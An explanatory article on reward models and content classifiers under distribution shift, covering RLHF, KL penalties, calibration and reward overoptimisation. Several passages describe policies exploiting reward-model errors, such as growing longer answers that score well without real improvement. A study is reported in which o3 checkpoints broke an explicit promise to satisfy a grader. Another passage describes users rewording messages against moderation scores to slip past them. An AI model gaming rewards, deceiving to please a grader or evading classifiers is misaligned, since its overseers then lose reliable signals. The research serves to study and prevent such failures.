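# How reward models and content classifiers lose accuracy as generators change, and how they can be kept accurate

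## What scoring models do and what it means for a generator to drift

A scorer is a machine-learning model that assigns a number to an item, such as a chatbot's reply, an image or a card payment. Two widely used kinds are reward models and content classifiers. A reward model estimates how much people would like a reply, and developers use its scores to train language models. A content classifier estimates the probability that an item belongs to some category, such as hate speech, fraud or machine-written text, and companies use its scores to decide what to block or pass to a human reviewer. The generator is whatever produces the items, whether a language model, an image model or a person.

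Reward models and content classifiers both learn from labelled examples collected at a particular time. Generators then change, and sometimes the rules for judging their output change too. Researchers call this drift, and it can make a scoring model unreliable even if it did well on its training examples. The people who run the model can retrain it on new labels, reweight the old ones, or prepare in advance through meta-learning (training a model so that a small later update adapts it well). The right choice depends on what changed and what sort of accuracy the model lost.

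### Content classifiers

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes content moderation as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy, then comparing that probability with a threshold chosen on a validation set.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the company Reflection. The classifier takes a user's request to an AI assistant, with or without the assistant's response, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default it flags an item if any score reaches 0.5. The developers treat 0.5 only as a starting point and advise each team to choose its own thresholds using a labelled sample of its own conversations, since the rate of false alarms may differ from the one they measured.

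Its labels came mostly from a jury of language models, which judged 60,361 training records against the company's written policy. On a sample that three human annotators also judged, the jury agreed with the human majority on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The labels are therefore estimates, and a scorer that matches them perfectly can still disagree with people some of the time.

### Reward models and the RLHF loop

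Few people could say reliably that a reply deserves 7.3 points, but most can say which of two replies they prefer. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs, through the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into a statement about the gap between two scores, $z = r_i - r_j$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts into a probability:

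$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 between two scores means a 50% chance of preferring the first item. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To train the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that gives one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. For each pair, with $y_c$ the reply the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, training reduces the loss

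$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A reward of 3.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and there is no natural cut-off between good and bad replies.

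The reward model is one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its basic form runs in this order:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and good replies. This gives the supervised model.
2. They sample pairs of replies from the supervised model, and annotators pick the better reply in each pair.
3. They train a reward model on those choices with the loss above.
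4. They make a copy of the supervised model, called the policy, and train it by reinforcement learning. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard early example, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many more rounds, and RLHF is one of several stages.

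The last step normally includes a restraint. Developers subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In practice, the training code samples a reply from the policy and computes $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to write a reply, its reward falls by $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. Lambert describes this penalty as still the most popular way to restrain the policy in 2026. It keeps the policy's replies similar to those the reward model was trained on, which limits overoptimisation, where the reward model's score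 keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The policy that maximises the formula is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, a reward model with more widely spread scores will move the policy further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even if it ranks replies no more accurately.

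### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

The usual measure for a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the reference labels. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, writes it as

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r^i_w > r^i_l\big]$$

where $r^i_w$ and $r^i_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the other reply in pair $i$. Guessing gives 50%. The figure depends heavily on which pairs go into it. During RLHF the reward model scores only on-policy outputs, meaning outputs sampled from the current version of the policy, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a public benchmark may mislead when those outputs look different from the benchmark's.

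For classifiers, the closest equivalent is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, define it as the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. This is pairwise accuracy over every pair of one positive and one negative item.

A working classifier needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't involve. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags. Reviewers can handle only a limited number of false alarms, so a common measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Ovalle and colleagues, for example, find the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of safe items are flagged and count the harmful items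 that score above it.

A classifier is well calibrated on a sample if 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are positive, and the same holds for every other score.

These measures can come apart. Suppose a classifier scores three harmful and three harmless outputs from an old generator, and a new generator writes in a style that halves every score:

| Generator | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | AUROC | Harmful flagged at 0.5 | Harmless flagged at 0.5 |
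|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 8/9 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| New | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 8/9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The scores rank the outputs equally well in both rows, with eight of the nine harmful–harmless pairs in the right order, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 now misses every harmful output. Calibration is also worse, because the average score falls from 0.57 to 0.28 even though half the outputs in each row are harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the old results exactly. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate would not have shown the failure, because under that metric the operator can choose a new threshold for each generator. Choosing one requires labelled outputs from the new generator.

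The ninth pair has a different problem. Its harmful output scored 0.60 and its harmless one 0.70, and no new threshold or rescaling will put them in the right order. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves in general that applying a strictly increasing function to every score preserves their order and therefore AUROC. Temperature scaling, which Hu (2026) applies to moderation models in *Safety-Flag*, is one such function. It divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. A constant above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a constant below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. This changes calibration but not the order of the scores, and because no score crosses 0.5, the default verdicts also stay the same.

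Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of probabilities with calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope near 1 means that the spread of the probabilities is about right, so the first set is too moderate and the last too extreme. All three have an AUROC of 0.825, which means they rank cases equally well. A scorer that gives more decisive scores after an update may therefore be no better at telling good outputs from bad.

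### Three kinds of shift

A scorer's input is $X$, and the correct label for that input is $Y$. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ changes. The terminology is messy, as they point out, and the technical names matter less than the distinctions.

The inputs can change while the correct label for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). When Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, a classifier that tracked opinions of a politician had to score longer tweets, although length alone doesn't make a tweet more favourable. Such a change could produce the halved scores in the table. Whether the classifier still ranks inputs correctly depends on how well its training examples cover the new inputs.

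In prior probability shift, or label shift, the proportion of each class changes but the items within each class look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when the same symptoms become more likely to mean the disease. This shift leaves AUROC and the true- and false-positive rates unchanged, but it can lower precision, the share of flagged items that are positive. A classifier that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives has a precision of 0.889 when half of all items are positive and 0.008 when one in a thousand is. Baygin and colleagues also work through this range.

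A change in class proportions also generally makes a calibrated classifier miscalibrated. If the operator knows the new proportions, they can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, without changing the order of the items. For example, a calibrated score of 0.5 from a setting where half the items are positive becomes 0.1 in a setting where one in ten is.

The hardest case is a change in the correct label for the same input (concept shift). After 2020, radiologists might diagnose COVID-19 from a chest X-ray pattern they would earlier have attributed to bacterial pneumonia. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a new loan policy. Content moderation is especially prone to concept shift because its labels depend on written rules. One criterion in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large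 Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) allows certain requests that mention harmful procedures, though many platforms might reasonably block them. When Ovalle and colleagues checked ten public benchmark sets against their own policy, two judge models both flagged about 16% of the original labels as conflicting with it. A platform that rewrites its rules creates the same kind of conflict with its old labels. The inputs may not change at all, in which case no amount of unlabelled data will reveal the problem.

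### Three kinds of generator

A newly released model is the simplest source of drift. Its developers did not build it to evade anyone's classifier, and it receives no feedback from the scorer. The change happens all at once at release, and the model then stays the same until the next version. Labels for whether a machine made an item are easy to get, because anyone with access to the model can produce as many known examples as they like, but somebody still has to judge whether an item breaks a rule.

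At the other extreme, a policy in RLHF receives a score for every reply it writes in training, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, whether or not they deserved their scores. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), one round of training is 6,000 steps of PPO. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the result as a shift in the inputs, in which the policy writes different replies but people's preference between any two given replies stays the same. Human annotators can supply correct labels by comparing new outputs from the current policy, but Ackermann and colleagues call this costly and time-consuming. Many experiments therefore replace the annotators with a gold reward model, a much larger reward model whose labels are treated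 as correct. Wolf and colleagues use one with 7 billion parameters to label the training data for reward models with 70 or 160 million.

Generators also include people who see verdicts and adapt, such as spammers, fraudsters and users trying to get a banned message through. They get feedback on each attempt, when a post disappears or a payment fails, and they decide how many attempts to make. Often they learn only whether an attempt succeeded, but some services disclose more. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation interface as returning a flag and a score for each category of harm, and hiding only the threshold that links them. Someone with access to it can reword a message and see whether the score falls. No KL penalty keeps these people near their earlier behaviour, and they can cause more than one kind of shift, since the share of attacks changes with their numbers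 and a platform may rewrite its rules in response. They also have reason to conceal the correct label, so it has to come from somebody else, such as a cardholder who disputes a charge or a moderator who reads the post, and it often comes after the harm.

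## Why training against a reward model makes it less accurate

In the basic form of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Its accuracy falls because the replies it has to score change, and its own scores drive that change. The process has four steps:

1. Developers fit the reward model on pairs of replies from the supervised model. These pairs contain plenty of examples of the replies that model writes often, and few of those it writes rarely.
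2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, including those that the reward model overrates.
3. High-scoring replies therefore include more than their share of overrated ones. The worst errors tend to involve unusual replies, because the training data had few labels that could correct them.
4. The policy writes more and more of these unusual replies, until the reward model is mostly scoring text of a kind on which nobody has tested it.

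*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Such an error does little harm while few replies contain an apology, but it distorts a large share of the scores once training has made apologies common.

### How optimisation selects errors

A numerical example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Answers A and B have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each appears 49% of the time. Answer C has a true quality of 0.4 and appears 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which equals 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The rewards are therefore 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C.

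The table compares the original policy with the optimal policies for two values of the KL penalty weight $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The last column gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs of different answers drawn from each policy.

| Policy | Share of A, B, C | Average reward | Average quality | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% |
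| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, most of the probability that moves goes from B to A, which improves quality. With $\beta = 0.02$, C dominates and quality falls below its starting level, even though the average reward is at its highest. The three scores are the same in every row. Accuracy had already dropped to 56% while quality was still rising, so in this example the reward model was failing on the policy's outputs before the policy got worse.

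Random noise in a reward model's score is less harmful than some other errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that is the true reward plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Higher-scoring replies are still better on average, so this noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies outside the reward model's training distribution, where a pattern that held in the training data no longer does.

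### A worked example with answer length

Their illustration is answer length, and they had seen trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Suppose that an answer of length $L$ has a true value of $4L - L^2$. The value rises until length 2, where it reaches 4, and then falls. The reward model simply gives longer answers higher scores. For two answers with lengths $a > b$, the difference in true value is

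$$(4a - a^2) - (4b - b^2) = (a-b)\,\big(4-(a+b)\big)$$

The first factor is positive, so the longer answer is better if the two lengths sum to less than 4 and worse if they sum to more. The reward model ranks the first kind of pair correctly and the second kind incorrectly. Its accuracy depends entirely on which lengths the policy produces:

| Lengths, uniform on | Pairwise accuracy | Average length | Average true value |
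|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100% | 1.0 | 2.92 |
| 1 to 3 | 50% | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| 2 to 3 | 0% | 2.5 | 3.67 |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 3.5 | 1.67 |

If the supervised model's answers have lengths between 0.5 and 1.5, no pair sums to more than 3, and the reward model passes any ranking test that uses those answers. When the lengths are between 1 and 3, half of all pairs sum to more than 4. When they are between 2 and 3, every pair does, so each further update makes the answers longer and worse. The average answer is still better than at the start (3.67 against 2.92), so a developer who only compared the trained policy with the original would see an improvement and might well keep training.

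*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal reasoning. The model's answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. In the second half of training, the training reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. The true reward stayed near zero throughout, so the model learned to score well without getting better at the task.

### Why more early data may not help

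More labels would seem to be the obvious remedy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that even an unlimited number of them may not be enough if they all come from the supervised model. Let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of replies from policy $\pi$. Call the supervised model $\pi^1$ and the current policy $\pi^i$, and define two sets of parameters:

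$$\theta^\circ = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta)$$

Collecting more replies from $\pi^1$ brings the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$. Scoring the current policy well requires $\theta^*$. Since $\theta^*$ is by definition the best choice for $\pi^i$,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

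The two sides are typically equal only at the first training step, when $\pi^i$ is still $\pi^1$. After that, they can still differ no matter how many early labels there are. When they do, the policy trains on the wrong reward, so it may never reach the best policy.

The gap arises because the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences everywhere. Fitting it is therefore a compromise that favours the replies that are common in the data. Suppose the reward model in the length example has the form $r = wL$, with one parameter $w$. The best $w$ is positive for lengths from 0.5 to 1.5 and negative for lengths from 2 to 3. A million extra pairs of short answers would only make the estimate of the positive value more precise.

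Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a bumpy two-dimensional reward function and a reward model that has only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's samples, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

The conclusion changes if the model class contains the true reward. Let the reward model be $r = aL + bL^2$, and suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They'll prefer length 1 to length 0.5 about 78% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.25 in true value. They'll prefer length 1.5 to length 1 about 68% of the time, a gap of 0.75. This gives two equations:

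$$0.5a + 0.75b = 1.25, \qquad 0.5a + 1.25b = 0.75$$

The solution, $a = 4$ and $b = -1$, gives the true value function. Short answers alone are enough to infer that answers longer than 2 get worse, because the preference for extra length already weakens among short answers.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general result of this kind. If the model class contains the truth and some regularity conditions hold, an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to old data also finds the right predictor for new data. Its excess loss on the new data is at most of order

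$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of old examples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the old and new distributions, which measure how much information a typical example gives about each parameter. The numerator is large when the new outputs depend on parameters that the old outputs give little information about. A large shift therefore requires many more labels, but enough labels solve the problem. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Reweighting the old examples, as Ackermann and colleagues propose, helps only in the misspecified case.

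Researchers have not settled which case applies to real reward models. Ge and colleagues suggest that very large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, whereas Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally lie outside what a reward model can represent. The labels also matter, because the calculation above relied on annotators disagreeing 22% of the time about one pair and 32% about the other. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Ackermann and colleagues, the gold reward model always picks the reply it scores higher. With such labels, the longer answer wins every comparison between lengths of 0.5 and 1.5, and the data fit $r = L$ just as well as $r = 4L - L^2$. Even a reward model of the right form might then fail on longer answers.

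### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far a policy can go before quality falls. They used GPT-3 models, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters labelling the data for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion. They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold scores followed these two curves:

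$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

- $R$ is the average gold score, measured from the initial policy's average and in units of the gold scores' standard deviation.
- $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ is the distance between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$.
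- The subscripts stand for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning.
- $\alpha$ is a fitted constant for how fast the score improves at first.
- $\beta$ is a fitted constant for how fast the gains turn into losses. It has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.

Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than it was at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. This curve can't be right very close to $d = 0$, because its slope there is infinite.

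For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size made little difference, and gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

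For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Best-of-$n$ only picks among replies that the initial policy writes, whereas PPO changes the policy at every step. This difference may explain why *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models that were off-policy, or whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ but lagged in PPO.

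Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on lists of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%.

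Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks everything correctly, so best-of-$n$ will not make quality fall. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

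*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which the reward stayed reliable. Over 100 training steps, the average reward remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, which the researchers checked against an answer key for all 25,600 samples. But this was a fairly mild test, because the run was short and 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong. Those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

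Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold if policies became able to manipulate the reward model deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In one test in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

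### What a KL penalty protects and what it costs

The KL penalty protects the reward model's accuracy by keeping the policy near the reward model's training data. In the length example, a penalty strong enough to hold lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 would keep the reward model's accuracy at 100%, but would also stop the policy from writing the best answers, which have length 2.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but no better on gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

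How far the policy can safely move depends partly on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule from a simplified model in which every reply's quality is an independent random draw. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

A KL budget well below $\log M$ leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and one well above it risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

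To test how the best achievable gold score depends on $M$, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that score. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score grows slowly with $M$. They optimised against the reward models by selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed model, and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

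A KL penalty is weakest against rare replies with very high scores. Suppose the reference model writes a certain reply one time in a million. A policy that writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates that reply by 100 points, the average reward rises by about 1 point with no improvement in quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under, say, a normal distribution, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty for diverging from the original model lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors,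 but they warn that future ones may not.

The penalty can also be too strict. In a summarisation experiment, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model but, partway through training, began measuring the penalty from the current policy instead of the supervised model. The gold model rated 67.5% of the resulting summaries above the reference summaries, compared with 59.6% under the original penalty, in a single run of each method. Lowering the weight of the original penalty also improved the gold score. The reward model was evidently still useful some way beyond the region where the original penalty had kept the policy.

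## How to tell whether a reward model still ranks outputs correctly

Developers can't easily predict how much a policy can change before its reward model stops ranking replies correctly, so they have to check during training. They can't use the average reward for this, because it rises both when replies improve and when the policy exploits an error in the reward model. Several other measurements can help, but each misses some kinds of failure.

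### Accuracy on old and new pairs

The easiest test is to measure pairwise accuracy on a fixed benchmark, because its pairs are already labeled. But in basic RLHF, neither the benchmark nor the reward model changes during training, so the result stays the same even if the reward model ranks the policy's latest replies badly.

A fixed benchmark can still compare two reward models, or two versions of one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports 72.3% accuracy for the original reward model, and 77.4% and 78.6% for versions updated alongside two different policies. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, rather than from the policies being trained, so these accuracies don't measure whether the updated models are better at ranking those policies' replies.

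In their two-dimensional example, Ackermann and colleagues draw two samples from the current policy and check whether the reward model and the gold reward agree on which is better. Because the pairs change with the policy, this test can detect a decline that the benchmark misses. Each check requires new labels.

A reward model can be more accurate than another on a preference dataset but less accurate on the policy's own replies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compares five reward models trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs from the initial policy. The one trained only on UltraFeedback was the best of the five on other UltraFeedback pairs (76.2%) and the worst on the initial policy's replies (58.7%). The one trained only on the policy's replies scored 63.0% on UltraFeedback and 66.0% on the policy's replies. In these experiments, reward models that did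 well only on UltraFeedback were poor at training policies, and the policies tended to exploit the reward models' errors.

### Comparing scores with a gold model

Researchers who have a gold reward model can compare its scores with those of the reward model being tested. They usually plot both models' average scores over training and treat a widening gap as a sign of overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues did this every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. They also compared the full distributions of scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring replies, which influence training most.

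They first rescale both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model that differs from the gold model only by a constant or by its units then counts as identical to it. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the reward model's scores, and $g$ and $g'$ are independent draws from the gold scores. The kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two scores, and it equals 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the experiments, the MMD fell at first, then rose again at high KL divergence, a mismatch that the average scores alone did not show.

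Neither the gap nor the MMD measures ranking. Suppose that four equally common replies to a prompt have gold scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and consider four possible reward models:

| Reward model's scores | Pairwise accuracy | Gap between averages | MMD after rescaling | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2.35, 2.45, 2.55, 2.65 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 |
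| 1, 2, 3, 14 | 100% | 2.5 | Above 0 | 27.5 |

The reward model that reverses the order has no gap and no discrepancy, because it assigns the same four scores, but to the wrong replies. The one that adds 10 to every score has a large gap but ranks the replies perfectly. The MMD is useful for cases like the last row, where the order is right but one score is far too high.

A team that relies on human annotators can calculate pairwise accuracy but neither of these measures, because it has the annotators' choices but no gold scores.

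### What a shrinking spread means

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, use a warning sign that needs no labels. They sampled two replies from the policy to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the reward model's two scores. The variance of these differences shrank as PPO went on, and by the end most pairs had nearly equal scores. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish between the policy's replies.

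Nearly equal scores are correct if the replies themselves have become more alike. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* notes that reward models often give almost identical scores to a group of replies late in training, when the replies are more similar.

Dou and colleagues' own data also suggest this. They measured how similar replies were, using shared word sequences and sentence embeddings. Similarity rose from 0.07 for the supervised model to 0.47 after PPO on prompts about harmlessness, from 0.04 to 0.29 on prompts about helpfulness, and from 0.06 to 0.36 on summaries. These figures cover all the replies in a test set, so they don't directly measure how much replies to the same prompt vary. Still, a policy whose replies have become this much more alike overall probably varies less on each prompt too.

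A simple model shows why the spread can't settle the matter. Suppose that a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Before training, the replies to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 in quality and 0.5 in error. The correlation between score and quality is then $\rho = 0.89$, and the pairwise accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 85\%$$

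Three different changes have these effects:

| Change | Variance of score differences | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.5 | 85% |
| Replies become more alike, which halves the spread of both quality and error | 0.625 | 85% |
| The score becomes a quarter as sensitive to quality | 0.625 | 65% |
| Errors become four times as large | 10 | 65% |

More similar replies and a less sensitive reward model reduce the variance of the reward scores by the same amount, but only the loss of sensitivity lowers accuracy. Larger errors lower accuracy just as much, but increase the variance. A monitor that tracked only the variance would raise a false alarm when replies became more similar and miss the larger errors.

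Dou and colleagues tested accuracy only on validation pairs from the original preference data, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Testing on labelled pairs from the later policy would show this.

### Why a small spread slows training

The spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast the policy learns, even when the ranking is correct. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, make a reply more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below, and the size of the change depends on the distance from the average. If three equally common replies have true qualities of 1, 0 and −1, a reward model that scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01 ranks them perfectly but produces a gradient only a hundredth as large as the true qualities would.

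*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* turns this into a theorem. Its reward variance is the variance of the scores among a policy's replies to one prompt. This is half the average squared difference between two independently sampled replies, so it is nearly the same quantity that Dou and colleagues tracked. Let $V$ be the average reward variance for the initial policy over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is then at least of order

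$$V^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. Under these assumptions, low variance makes the gradient small and limits how fast it can grow, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly.

For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each reply, the paper proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve true quality. Training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good reply a much higher score than all the others.

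The experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a strong public reward model as the gold model. The researchers trained policies on the five reward models described above, on the gold reward, and on a version of the gold reward with the same ranking but compressed scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale because multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.

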